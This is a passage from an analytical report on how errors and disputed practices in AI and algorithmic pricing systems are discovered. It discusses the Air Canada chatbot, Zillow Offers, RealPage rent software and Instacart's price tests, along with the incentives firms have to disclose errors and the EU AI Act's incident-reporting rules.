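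The airline and Moffatt exchanged emails for almost three months. Then Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and three days later an employee admitted that it contained "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund. A year later, the tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees. The decision contains nothing about other passengers who may have received the same advice. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so the chatbot may not have used AI.

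This case complicates the rival explanation, that what matters is who bears the loss. The chatbot had offered Moffatt a discount. If the airline had honoured the offer, it would have lost about C$650. Because it refused, Moffatt bore the loss until the tribunal made the airline pay. So even after a firm learns of an error, it can influence who bears the loss.

That creates a risk of circular reasoning. If a researcher classifies cases by who bore the loss in the end, slow repair will correlate with customer losses almost by definition, because customers still bear the loss when firms refuse to pay. Classifying by who lost money first avoids most of this problem. Moffatt, for example, had paid full fare before anyone at the airline knew about the chatbot's answer.

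### When overpaying shows up in the accounts

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell. Its AI pricing models had to predict what a home would sell for three to six months later. If an offer was too high, the seller had no reason to complain, so Zillow had to find the error itself.

Zillow's accounts helped it detect its losses on homes. In November 2021 Zillow (2021) announced that it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. It wrote off $304 million for the third quarter and expected to lose another $240–265 million, mostly on homes it was still due to buy. It also announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of the company's staff.

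Revenue alone would have given the opposite impression. Zillow's home-buying division had revenue of $1.19 billion that quarter, more than six times as much as a year earlier, while its pre-tax loss grew from $76 million to $422 million. The problem showed because accounting rules required Zillow to compare what it paid for each home with what it could sell the home for. No accounting rule requires a hotel to compare what a guest paid with the price a correct model would have set.

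Investors who later sued Zillow allege that its managers also made the error worse. According to the summary of their allegations by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), Zillow was falling behind its competitors, so managers began adding up to 7% to the prices that the model recommended. On a home the model valued at $400,000, that could mean an offer of as much as $428,000. Zillow's purchases more than doubled in one quarter, and it told investors in August 2021 that better pricing models had helped.

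*Brief in Opposition* (Berman, Matt and colleagues, 2026), written by the investors' lawyers, dates the additions from March 2021. It says Zillow later gave its pricing error as up to 7% in some instances, about the same as the managers had added. If so, calling this an AI failure is too simple, because some of the overpayment was a deliberate human decision. The models may also have been inaccurate, since Zillow's chief executive said when the business closed that the company couldn't predict prices well enough to make it safe.

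Zillow bore the loss itself, which gave it a reason to find the error but not to tell its investors promptly. In October 2021 it blamed a pause in buying homes on a backlog of renovations. Two days before Zillow announced the closure of its home-buying business, the financial firm KeyBanc reported that the company was listing many homes for less than it had paid. In October 2026 Zillow agreed to pay investors $212.5 million to settle a lawsuit, subject to court approval (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). No trial has tested the investors' allegations.

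### Comparing the six cases

The approximate times in this table run from the start of the system or disputed practice (in Air Canada's case, from the wrong answer) until the organisation acknowledged a problem.

| Case | Use and technology | Who lost first | Who exposed the problem | Time to acknowledgement | What the organisation did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank | Cost-cutting, AI | The bank, and staff facing redundancy | Staff and their union | 2 months | Withdrew 45 job cuts |
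| Klarna | Cost-cutting, AI | Klarna and its customers | Customers | About a year | Hired some people, kept the chatbot |
| Zillow Offers | Revenue-generating, AI adjusted by managers | Zillow | Zillow's accounts and outside analysts | 8 months | Closed the business |
| Air Canada | Cost-cutting, unknown type of chatbot | A passenger | The passenger | 3 months | Paid after a tribunal's order |
| MiDAS | Cost-cutting, simpler automation | Benefit claimants | Claimants and a state review | Over 3 years | Settled for $20 million |
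| nH Predict | Cost-cutting, AI | Patients, allegedly | Patients and Senate investigators | None by August 2026 | Contests the lawsuit |

The organisations that lost money themselves were not consistently faster to acknowledge a problem. Air Canada acknowledged its problem sooner than Zillow or Klarna, once a customer had sent it proof. Six cases are also too few to settle the question. Even if all three organisations in the top half of the table had been faster than all three in the bottom half, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20.

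The cases seem to differ more clearly in what happened next. Commonwealth Bank, Klarna and Zillow changed course at about the time they admitted the problem, whereas Moffatt waited another year to be repaid and Michigan's claimants almost six. These responses aren't directly comparable, because changing course stops further losses, while a refund makes up for past ones. Air Canada said quite quickly that it would update its chatbot and resisted only the refund. Zillow stopped buying homes within weeks but agreed to compensate its investors only five years later. A firm that has lost only its own money has nobody to repay, but these organisations were slow to repay other people whatever the system was for.

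The size of each loss also matters. Zillow's expected write-offs came to as much as $569 million on nearly 18,000 homes, or roughly $32,000 per home. The Australian insurer's pricing rule, which took back discounts, cost customers about A$34 per renewal. A firm also adds up its losses in one place. If a hotel undercharges 10,000 guests by $20 each, it loses $200,000 and someone will probably ask why. If it overcharges them by the same amount, each guest sees a loss of $20 at most, and none can see the total.

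These cases include only failures that someone found, and failures that hurt customers come to light differently from those that hurt the firm. Moffatt pursued a claim for C$880 without a lawyer, but other passengers with the same claim may have given up. The known failures that hurt customers are therefore likely to be the ones customers could recognise and prove. Failures that hurt the firm tend to become public when they are too large to fix quietly, and a bank that corrects a bad staffing forecast within a week won't make the news. Both omissions would make the real difference between the two groups larger than the table suggests. Other omissions would make it smaller, because firms also suffer losses they never notice, such as sales lost when a lead-scoring model ranks buyers too low.

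Surveys of companies could avoid some of these problems by asking about failures that never became public. An IBM survey found that only one in four AI projects delivers its promised return, according to Fortune. That figure doesn't separate revenue-generating projects from cost-cutting ones, and it measures disappointing returns rather than failures. An insurer's model that wrongly refused thousands of claims could easily count as a success by that measure. A more useful survey would ask what each system was for, who lost money when it failed, who noticed and how long that took. It would still miss errors that managers hadn't discovered.

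### What purpose adds

The direct test compares revenue-generating and cost-cutting errors that both cost other people money. The revenue errors appear to stay hidden longer. The Australian insurer's pricing rule ran for about five years before an outside provider flagged the error. MiDAS ran for less than two years before claimants sued and the faulty decisions ended, and Air Canada's passenger discovered the chatbot's mistake within months.

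However, some of those who lost money in these cases could notice the problem more easily than others. Michigan's claimants knew that the state had accused them, and Moffatt knew that the airline had refused a refund. The insurer's customers received renewal documents with correct arithmetic. In the Medicare coding cases, which also involve revenue, the government can't tell from a diagnosis whether it is true. In these examples, the revenue errors that hurt others are also hard to see, so either the revenue purpose or the difficulty of seeing the errors could explain the delays.

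Two hypothetical errors help separate the effect of purpose from that of visibility to the customer. Suppose an insurer's model, used to cut costs, pays $4,000 towards a car repair when the policy entitles the driver to $4,400. The driver may assume that $4,000 is all the policy covers. Suppose also that an online shop makes a revenue error by charging a customer twice for one order, which the customer can spot on a bank statement. The underpaid repair should stay hidden much longer than the double charge if visibility matters more than purpose. If purpose matters more, we should see the reverse, but it seems unlikely that the double charge would stay hidden longer.

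On this evidence, knowing a model's purpose adds little once we know who bears the loss and whether they can see it. Purpose may still be a useful rough guide, because people usually learn when they are refused money but can't tell from a price alone that it is too high. An insurer's records could provide a better test, because insurers use models both to set premiums and to settle claims, and the same customers lose if either model errs in the insurer's favour. An auditor could draw a random sample of premiums and claim payments from the past five years, recalculate them, and compare how long the errors in each had gone unnoticed.

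## How the algorithmic pricing cases came to light

Outsiders can seldom recalculate a company's prices from its own records, so the people who exposed the best-known algorithmic pricing practices had to rely on what they could observe. Reporters worked out how RealPage, a Texas software company, helped American landlords set rents. Volunteers who all shopped at the same time found that the grocery delivery company Instacart was showing customers different prices. Nobody has shown that the software malfunctioned in either case, so these cases are better evidence of how pricing practices become public, and of what staff knew beforehand, than of how often pricing models fail.

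### How RealPage's software set rents

RealPage's main pricing programs were YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management, which it launched in 2020. The fullest account of them is the US Department of Justice's amended complaint, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). No court has tried its allegations, though many of them quote the companies' own documents.

According to the Department of Justice, landlords' systems sent RealPage lease details every night, including rents after discounts. RealPage's AI Revenue Management program used machine learning on millions of leases to model supply and demand. Its YieldStar program did not include this step, so it was closer to simpler automation. Each day, both programs recommended a rent for each type of flat in a building. They compared the building with nearby competitors, using private data those competitors had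 also sent to RealPage, and estimated how far the rent could rise before the landlord lost a lease.

The government alleges that several built-in rules favoured higher rents. The programs never recommended less than the lowest rent among comparable buildings, but they could recommend more than the highest. A feature that spread out lease end dates could raise a rent but never lower it. Under another rule, called the governor, the program recommended a newly calculated rent if it would bring in more revenue than the day before, but recommended the recent average if the best available rent would bring in less.

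A rule like the governor could turn errors that average out to zero into overcharges. Suppose the right rent is $2,000, but noise in the data makes the model calculate $1,940 on half of all days and $2,060 on the other half. If the rule accepts the increases but replaces the cuts with a recent average of $2,000, the recommendations average $2,030. They then rise further as the $2,060 days enter the recent average. The size of the effect would depend on how noisy the model was and how often landlords overrode it.

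Estimates of how often landlords followed RealPage's rent recommendations vary. Former RealPage employees told the news organisation ProPublica that landlords adopted as many as 90% of them. RealPage put the national average at 40–50%, counting a recommendation as accepted if the final rent was within 1% of it. More than 85% of final rents were within 5% of the recommendation, but that still left landlords some discretion, since 5% of a $2,000 rent is $100.

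### Sixteen years in public view

Landlords, investors and regulators knew about YieldStar, RealPage's rent-setting software, years before ProPublica published its investigation in October 2022, but few tenants did. Camden, a large landlord, was using it by 2006. RealPage told landlords on its website that YieldStar could help them outperform the market by 3% to 7%, and in 2017 its chief executive told investors that a client had earned more by raising rents and leaving more flats empty. The Department of Justice spent months that year examining RealPage's purchase of a rival program, Lease Rent Options, then allowed it.

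ProPublica's reporters relied largely on what the industry had said about itself in promotional videos, calls with investors and interviews with former employees, including one of YieldStar's main designers. They combined property data with press releases and employees' accounts to see how widely landlords used the software in one Seattle neighbourhood. Ten companies managed 70% of the 9,066 apartments there, and all ten used RealPage's pricing software in at least some of their buildings. James Nelson, a retired bank examiner who moved to Seattle in 2018, had reached a similar conclusion on his own by looking up which technology the big landlords used.

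RealPage told ProPublica that it used combined market data lawfully and that its software gave more weight to a building's own supply and demand than to competitors' rents. It also said the software lowered rents when demand fell. The company added that landlords who set rents by hand typically phone their competitors to ask what they charge, which could carry a greater risk of collusion.

### What landlords and their staff noticed

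Property staff questioned the software's rents mainly when flats stood empty. Nicole Lott, who managed a building near Dallas, said leasing "slowed down to a crawl" after YieldStar recommended steep increases. She and her colleagues asked for a review, and the landlord raised rents more gradually. A former RealPage executive said property staff typically objected to 10–20% of recommendations.

Some landlords thought the software had malfunctioned. According to the Department of Justice, one complained in June 2023 that "something in your model is broken" because the program wasn't cutting rents enough to fill its flats. RealPage replied that the model predicted more revenue from fewer leases at higher rents. A RealPage data scientist explained elsewhere that the model "really wants to reduce rent" but that a rule called revenue protection prevented it. The apparent fault was part of the design.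 The landlord noticed it because it was paying for empty flats, but a landlord has no reason to complain when a tenant accepts an excessive rent.

Landlords who used RealPage's pricing advisers agreed to judge the software by revenue growth rather than by how many flats were occupied, which made them less likely to object to high rents. At Camden, tenant turnover rose by about 15 percentage points in 2006 while revenue grew 7.4%. Its chief executive, Ric Campo, later described the result as $10 million in income from "driving revenue and pushing people out". When ProPublica reminded him of the remark, he said it "sounds awful" and did not reflect how Camden saw its tenants. Camden had seen the turnover and decided that the revenue was worth it, so the turnover was not an undetected error.

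Companies also had legal warnings. In a 2018 training document for Lease Rent Options, which relied mainly on information that landlords entered themselves, RealPage told clients that it couldn't update competitors' rents for them because this could count as illegal price collusion. The government argues that YieldStar and AI Revenue Management did exactly that. One potential client told RealPage that its use of other landlords' data was "classic price fixing". In late 2022, after the press coverage, RealPage added a warning about competition law to its meetings for landlords. These examples show that some people had recognised the legal risk, but not how common such worries were, because prosecutors selected the examples.

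Jeffrey Roper, who helped design YieldStar, knew that risk from an earlier case. He had worked at Alaska Airlines when it and other carriers began using software, a simpler form of automation, to share planned fares before publishing them. The Department of Justice estimated that the practice cost passengers more than $1 billion between 1988 and 1992, and eight airlines agreed to change how they used the technology. Roper told ProPublica that he and the other creators of the airline software hadn't understood the legal implications, and that he took care to avoid collusion when building YieldStar.

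### The lawsuits so far

Tenants began suing RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators in late 2022. The federal government and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added several landlords as defendants the following January. In November 2025 RealPage agreed to settle with the federal government. According to the Department of Justice, the company must remove or redesign features that limited rent decreases, stop surveying landlords for sensitive information and accept a court-appointed monitor. A judge approved the agreement in 2026. It also bars RealPage from using landlords' confidential data to help other landlords set rents, the television station WSOC-TV reported.

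RealPage did not admit wrongdoing, and the settlement decided no question of fact or law. The company insists that its data have historically pushed rents lower, according to the property news site The Real Deal (2025). RealPage also argued that the federal settlement had ended the states' claims, but around the start of October 2026 the court refused to dismiss the case (Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026)).

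The tenants' lawsuit ended in settlements worth nearly $360 million, which a federal court approved in October 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The companies that settled deny wrongdoing. According to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the agreement covers people who paid rent between October 2018 and November 2025. Anyone who moved out of a YieldStar building before October 2018 therefore gets nothing.

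RealPage's pricing was intentional, and its legality is still disputed. It would count as a failure only if it broke the law.

### How much the software raised rents

A simple comparison of rents can't separate the software's effect from the market's. Landlords may adopt the software in cities where rents are already rising, and it may respond to a housing shortage faster than a person would. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, collected data on which management companies adopted pricing software and compared rents and occupancy across buildings from 2005 to 2019. Landlords that used the software charged lower rents in downturns and higher rents in recoveries. An earlier draft of the paper also found that occupancy during recoveries was lower in markets where more landlords used the software.

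The first finding partly supports RealPage's defence, but it doesn't contradict the government's claim that built-in rules held rents up. Software can cut rents faster than a hesitant manager and still cut them by less than its model recommends.

Calder-Wang and Kim then tested whether landlords with the same software priced as competitors or as if they were one company. In tests of this kind, researchers calculate what costs would make each explanation fit the prices. The two firms in the earlier worked example, whose products cost nothing to make, would charge 33.3 if they competed and 50 if they set prices together. A researcher who sees them charge 50 but doesn't know their costs can't tell from the price alone whether they are acting together with costs of zero or competing with costs of 25 per unit.

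To judge whether competition or joint pricing better explains the prices, the researcher looks for something that should affect competition but not costs, such as a neighbouring landlord adopting the same software. Joint pricing is more plausible when the prices are consistent with competition only if a building's costs jumped whenever a neighbour adopted the software.

Joint pricing fitted the rental data better. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that it raised rents on 4.2 million flats by an average of $25 a month, or about $1.3 billion a year in total. At that rate, the tenants' settlements would cover less than four months of the extra rent.

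A separate estimate by White House economists (2024) is about three times as high. It put the cost of coordinated pricing at more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*, a summary by an American housing charity. The two estimates cover different years, and rents rose sharply in between. The White House figure also excludes any benefits of more responsive pricing, so it doesn't measure the software's overall effect on rents.

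Other results are mixed. *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (2026) summarizes earlier research that found rents about 4% higher, during certain periods, in markets where every landlord uses pricing software. It also reports that RealPage's 2017 purchase of its rival led to no market-wide rent increase. The second result is weak evidence of the software's effect, since landlords were already using both programs before the purchase.

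High rents and a good fit with joint pricing don't prove that landlords agreed to anything. Firms can reach the joint price by mistake, as the omitted-rival error showed, although RealPage's programs did take rivals into account. Pooled information can also change prices without collusion. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary paper by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), tries to separate the effect of sharing information from that of collusion. Calder-Wang and Kim's data end before RealPage launched AI Revenue Management, so the $25 estimate describes the older software and can't show whether machine learning made the effect larger or smaller.

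### A malfunction that lowered prices

Staff at two British companies reacted quickly when their pricing software failed in customers' favour. The companies sold celebrity posters on Amazon and had agreed not to undercut each other. They programmed their software with simple rules to undercut all sellers except each other. Sometimes it malfunctioned and one company undercut the other. "Presume your software is broken," an employee wrote to the rival firm, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Algorithmic Pricing and AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance* (2026).

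The UK's competition regulator took action against both sellers in 2016, and the emails made their agreement explicit. The sellers intended the unlawful agreement, but the occasional undercutting was a malfunction. It benefited customers, and the seller who stood to lose sales noticed it. If the software had instead stopped undercutting other sellers, customers would have paid more, but neither company would have had the same reason to complain. The case involves only two small sellers, but it provides a rare public record of how staff reacted to a pricing fault.

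### What the Instacart shoppers found

In December 2025 Consumer Reports published a test of Instacart's prices that it had run with More Perfect Union and the think tank Groundwork Collaborative. The groups asked 437 volunteers to fill identical baskets at the same time and analysed 193 of the results, according to *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026). About three quarters of the items appeared at more than one price. Some prices differed by as much as 23%, and basket totals varied by about 7% on average.

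Groundwork Collaborative's *Statement From Groundwork’s Lindsay Owens on FTC’s Personalized Pricing Inquiry* (2026) calls these experiments "AI-enabled" and says they could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. A 7% price difference adds up to $1,200 on about $17,000 of groceries, so a household would lose that much only if it kept being charged the higher prices. If Instacart reassigned customers for each test, most households would sometimes pay more and sometimes less.

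Instacart described the tests as "limited, short-term, and randomized" and said it did not use personal or behavioural information to set item prices. It also says that the retailers it serves set the prices on Instacart's website. But Target told Consumer Reports that it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not directly share price information with it, so it is unclear who set the prices in the Target tests.

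Instacart said its Target tests had ended. According to James, Consumer Reports later added that Instacart had withdrawn the tool that produced these simultaneous price differences at Target and Costco.

Instacart ran these tests intentionally, so they were a failure only if the company broke a promise or the law. The volunteer shoppers' results don't show whether it did, when the tests started, or whether any employee objected to them. At RealPage, the comparable evidence came from documents and testimony in the government's case.

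A firm can use such tests to catch mistakes like the omitted-rival error, but most customers dislike them. In a survey by the same researchers, 72% of recent Instacart users said they did not want the company to charge different people different prices for any reason. A shop that stops testing in response loses this way of catching mistakes. It could vary prices from week to week instead, but then it would struggle to separate the effect of price from that of holidays or the weather.

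### What one customer can't see

A single shopper sees one price and has nothing to compare it with. Checking again the next day doesn't help much, because the shop may have changed the price for everyone. When many people look at the same item in the same shop at the same time, any difference in the prices they see must come from how the shop treats its customers.

A small group is enough to detect different prices if the shop charges many people more, but not if it charges only a few. The table gives the chance that a group sees at least two different prices for one item, assuming the shop randomly assigns each person a normal or higher price.

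| Customers who get the higher price | 1 shopper | 2 shoppers | 10 shoppers | 40 shoppers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 0% | 18% | 65% | 99% |
| 1% | 0% | 2% | 10% | 33% |

Finding a price difference is easier than explaining it. To learn whether a shop charges richer people more, the organisers would need to know each volunteer's income. If all 193 shoppers had looked at one item, with half seeing the higher price and half being rich, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 20 percentage points between the shares of rich and other shoppers who saw the higher price. It would probably miss a weaker link between income and price.

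People who shop together to compare the prices they're shown can't detect an inflated price if they all see the same one. Comparing several sellers may not help if they all use the same software. When Amanda Tolep's landlord in Seattle raised her rent by a third, she looked at nearby buildings and found similar prices. ProPublica reported that her landlord had adopted YieldStar years earlier. She had also been paying a reduced pandemic rent, so part of the increase may have been the end of a discount. She couldn't tell from her search whether the market or the software had raised the rents around her.

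Tenants can detect a shared overcharge if they pool their rents and compare buildings with and without the software, but they need far more data than Instacart's shoppers did. Suppose the software adds $25 a month and rents for similar flats typically vary by $200. Tenants would need rents from about 1,000 flats in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to know which landlords use the software and be sure that the two groups of buildings are otherwise alike. Calder-Wang and Kim had to collect much of that information by hand.

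### The Federal Trade Commission's questions

US regulators are now asking companies directly how they set prices. On 28 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered nine companies to provide information for a study of personalised pricing and pay (FTC (2026)). They are the airlines Delta, United and JetBlue, the ride companies Uber and Lyft, the delivery companies DoorDash and Instacart, and the retailers Target and Walmart. The FTC issued the orders under a power to study markets without a specific law enforcement purpose, and they aren't a finding that any of the companies did anything wrong.

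The FTC wants the "inputs, tools and procedures" behind prices, including whether companies use personal data or loyalty scheme membership. Each shopper sees only their own price, and although shoppers can compare prices, they can't see these inputs. The ride and delivery companies must also explain how they set pay for workers, who see only their own offers. That pay may depend on how drivers use their phones or which offers they accepted in the past.

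The FTC went to these companies because of the limits of an earlier study. In 2024, it questioned eight firms that supplied pricing tools or advice, but it now says it "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from them, according to *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026).

*FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal* (Durbin, 2026), an Associated Press report, notes that several of the nine companies deny personalising prices. Delta says it has never used or tested fares that target customers with individual offers based on personal data, and has no plans to. JetBlue says its fares depend on demand and seat availability, and that all customers have access to the same fares. Walmart says it doesn't use income, shopping history or willingness to pay to set prices. Groundwork Collaborative argues that the companies that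 insist they "price products, not people" should have no trouble answering the FTC.

These denials concern only one way a pricing model can go wrong. Groundwork Collaborative also says Delta announced plans to use AI pricing tools on 20% of its domestic flights. Delta could do that without personal data by having a model predict demand for each flight and offering everyone the same fare. If the model overestimated demand, every passenger would overpay, and the company's statement would still be true. If a company did use personal data, a mistake in a customer's profile, like those Home Depot's customers found, could result in that customer being offered a price meant for someone else.

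Personalised prices may be legal even if the FTC finds them. In August 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a draft policy under which a business may be breaking the law if it doesn't tell customers how it uses their data to set prices. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency had no authority to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances (MLex's *US FTC seeking input on enforcement policy on personalized pricing* (2026)).

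The nine companies have 45 days from receiving their orders to reply, so their answers are due around the middle of December 2026. The public may have to wait much longer for the findings, because the FTC has given no timetable for publishing them and Ferguson declined to release the full results of the 2024 study.

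## When a firm gains by looking for an error and reporting it

Regulators like the FTC can question only a few firms at a time, so they would learn of more pricing errors if firms reported their own. But a firm that reports an overcharge usually has to refund money it might otherwise have kept.

### What it costs to own up

A firm that cares only about money will report an overcharge if

repayment + reduced fine < chance of outside discovery × (repayment + full fine)

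Suppose a firm finds that its pricing model has overcharged customers by $10 million. There is a 20% chance that an outsider will discover this, in which case the firm must repay the money and pay a $10 million fine. If the firm reports the error itself, it must still repay the money, but the regulator waives the fine. Reporting therefore costs $10 million, more than the $4 million that silence costs on average (20% of $20 million), so the firm keeps quiet.

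The regulator has already waived the whole fine, so it can lower the cost of reporting further only by letting the firm keep some of the money. Reporting breaks even only if the chance of discovery rises to 50% or the full fine rises to $40 million. The fine has to be larger when discovery is less likely.

| Chance of outside discovery | Full fine at which reporting a $10 million overcharge breaks even |
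|---|---|
| 5% | $190 million |
| 10% | $90 million |
| 20% | $40 million |
| 50% | $10 million |
| 80% | $2.5 million |

A firm can also correct the error without telling anyone. New customers then pay the right price, but earlier ones don't get their money back unless someone else finds out.

A firm faces no such dilemma with an undercharge. If the model had charged $10 million too little, finding the error would let the firm stop the loss and perhaps bill some customers for the difference. The firm would owe no refunds and would rarely have anything to admit to a regulator.

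Economists have long argued for lighter penalties for firms that report their own violations. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) identify two benefits of self-reporting. The authorities save the cost of detecting people who report themselves, and those people bear less risk because their penalty is certain. The authorities can keep the deterrent equally strong by setting the fine for a firm that reports at about what it would have paid on average if it had stayed silent.

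In the example, that would be $4 million, so the firm would keep $6 million of its customers' money. Regulators may accept this for a fine, but few would for a refund. If a regulator insists on full repayment, it has to raise the expected cost of not reporting instead, through larger fines or better detection.

### Why a firm may prefer not to know

Larger fines have a drawback. A firm can report only what it knows, and the law often punishes a firm more severely if it knew about an error and hid it. Suppose a firm that never noticed its overcharge has to repay the money if an outsider finds out, but pays no fine. With a 20% chance of discovery, the average costs are:

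| | $10 million fine for hiding the error | $40 million fine for hiding the error |
|---|---|---|
| Firm never finds the overcharge | $2 million | $2 million |
| Firm finds it and keeps quiet | $4 million | $10 million |
| Firm finds it and reports it | $10 million | $10 million |

The $40 million fine makes reporting the error cost the same as hiding it. But it also raises the cost of finding the error from $4 million to $10 million, while a firm that never looks still expects to pay $2 million.

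Better outside detection doesn't have this drawback. If outsiders were certain to find the overcharge, a firm that hadn't looked would pay $10 million, the same as one that had looked and reported it.

In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) analyse firms' incentive to stay ignorant of their products' risks. In their model, firms can pay to learn how much harm their products do. If disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good results and hide bad ones. Buyers distrust a firm that publishes nothing, but they can't be sure it is hiding a bad result because it may never have run a test.

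A simple example shows how much a duty to disclose can discourage testing. Suppose a product costs nothing to make and is equally likely to do each buyer no harm or $40 of harm. The most that its 1,000 potential buyers would pay for a harmless version ranges evenly from $0 to $100. If buyers know the product is harmless, the firm's best price is $50 and it earns $25,000. If they know it is harmful, the best price is $30 and the firm earns $9,000. If they know nobody has tested it, they expect $20 of harm, and the firm earns $16,000.

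When the firm must publish its results, testing raises its average profit from $16,000 to $17,000, so it will pay at most $1,000 for a test. If it may hide a bad result, and half of all similar firms have run tests, buyers expect about $27 of harm from a firm that reports nothing, and that firm earns roughly $13,400. A test gives the firm an even chance of raising that to $25,000, and a bad result, kept hidden, doesn't reduce its sales. The firm will therefore pay up to about $5,800 for a test, nearly six times as much as when it must publish.

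Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure makes firms share more of what they know, but voluntary disclosure can give them more reason to find out. The choice doesn't matter in their model if firms always have to compensate buyers for harm, because buyers then don't need the information. That result doesn't apply to hidden overcharges, because firms don't compensate customers for losses that nobody has found.

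Other models lead to different conclusions. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concludes that sellers should have to disclose what they learn about an item's value, partly because voluntary disclosure encourages too much investigation. But *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* argues that mandatory disclosure is no longer ideal when owners know more than buyers even before investigating. A manager who suspects a fault in the firm's pricing software is in a similar position to those owners. All this work is theoretical, so it can't show how many firms avoid checking their prices because they would have to disclose what they found.

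### A duty to look

Polinsky and Shavell note that mandatory disclosure would clearly be better if the government could perfectly control how much firms investigate. A duty to look is an attempt at such control, and it can be cheap to enforce.

Suppose the firm thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has overcharged customers by $10 million, and the fine for hiding an overcharge is $40 million. Finding the error would raise the firm's expected cost by $8 million, so a check costs it $800,000 on average, plus perhaps $200,000 to carry out. A fine of just over $1 million for skipping the check would make the firm do it, provided the regulator always notices a skipped check. A skipped check is much easier to notice than a hidden overcharge, because the regulator can ask for the results.

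The check might also find an undercharge. If there is a 10% chance of one, and correcting it would bring in $10 million over the next few years, that chance is worth $1 million to the firm. A check for both kinds of error then breaks even, while a check only for undercharges gains the firm $800,000. Even a firm with no wish to cheat anyone therefore has a financial reason to check only for undercharges. A duty to look for errors has to cover both kinds.

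A testing requirement also has to specify the right test. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of US bicycle makers, who must test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. An insurance regulator could make a similar mistake by requiring insurers to check that each customer receives the advertised percentage discount. IAL's pricing rule would have passed that check because it raised the starting price and left the percentage discount unchanged.

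Another approach is to stop ignorance from being a defence. Under the US False Claims Act, the law behind the lawsuits over Medicare diagnoses, a firm acts "knowingly" if it deliberately avoids the truth or recklessly disregards it. A medical insurer therefore can't protect itself by telling reviewers not to look. But the Act covers money owed to the government, not overcharges to hotel guests or tenants.

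### What the EU's AI Act covers

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. It is one of the few laws that require firms to report AI failures, but it covers few pricing systems. Apart from AI in certain regulated products, a system counts as high-risk only if the Act lists its use, and the only pricing it lists is for life and health insurance sold to individuals.

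| Use of AI | Usual purpose | On the high-risk list? |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing hotel rooms, groceries, flats or flights | Revenue-generating | No |
| Pricing home or motor insurance | Revenue-generating | No |
| Pricing life or health insurance | Revenue-generating | Yes |
| Ranking sales leads for cars | Revenue-generating | No |
| Judging whether people can repay a loan | Both | Yes |
| Deciding who receives public benefits | Cost-cutting | Yes |

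The list reflects how seriously a decision can affect someone's life, not how likely anyone is to notice a mistake. It would probably include an AI system that did the same job as Michigan's MiDAS, even though people usually find out when they are accused of fraud. It doesn't include a supermarket's pricing model, whose customers may never learn that they were overcharged.

Errors in listed systems often wouldn't qualify either. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a system malfunctions if it doesn't work as intended or as well as its provider stated. But the provider has to report a malfunction only if it leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The draft describes serious harm to property as damage that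 leaves it unfit for its purpose, which doesn't seem to cover overcharges.

The draft also counts only those breaches of fundamental rights that interfere with them significantly and on a large scale. One of its examples is a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region. A health insurer whose model overcharged everyone by 5% would therefore probably not have to report the error, but an insurer that overcharged people from one ethnic group might. Whether very large overcharges must be reported is open to some argument, because the Commission says judgements of seriousness should generally consider the monetary value of the harm.

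Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider normally has up to 15 days to report a serious incident after the provider or, in some cases, the firm using the system becomes aware of it. The article requires an investigation only after the report. On its own, this duty gives firms little reason to look for errors. The Act partly makes up for this by also requiring providers to monitor their high-risk systems in use. How well that works will depend on what providers have to monitor, and the Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

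Records may disappear before anyone needs them. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out that the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short for firms to recognise a slow attack on an AI agent. It could also be too short for a slow overcharge, since IAL's rule ran for more than five years.

### The postponed timetable

The EU has also postponed its main rules for high-risk AI systems through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) moves the rules' start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

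Pustozerova and colleagues note that Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. But the EU postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, so a life insurer probably does not have to report anything under Article 73 before December 2027.

The Council's text exempts high-risk systems already in use on the new start date unless their design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An insurer that launches a pricing model in November 2027 might therefore never have to report the model's errors. This could depend on whether regular retraining counts as a significant design change.

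### California's law and wider proposals

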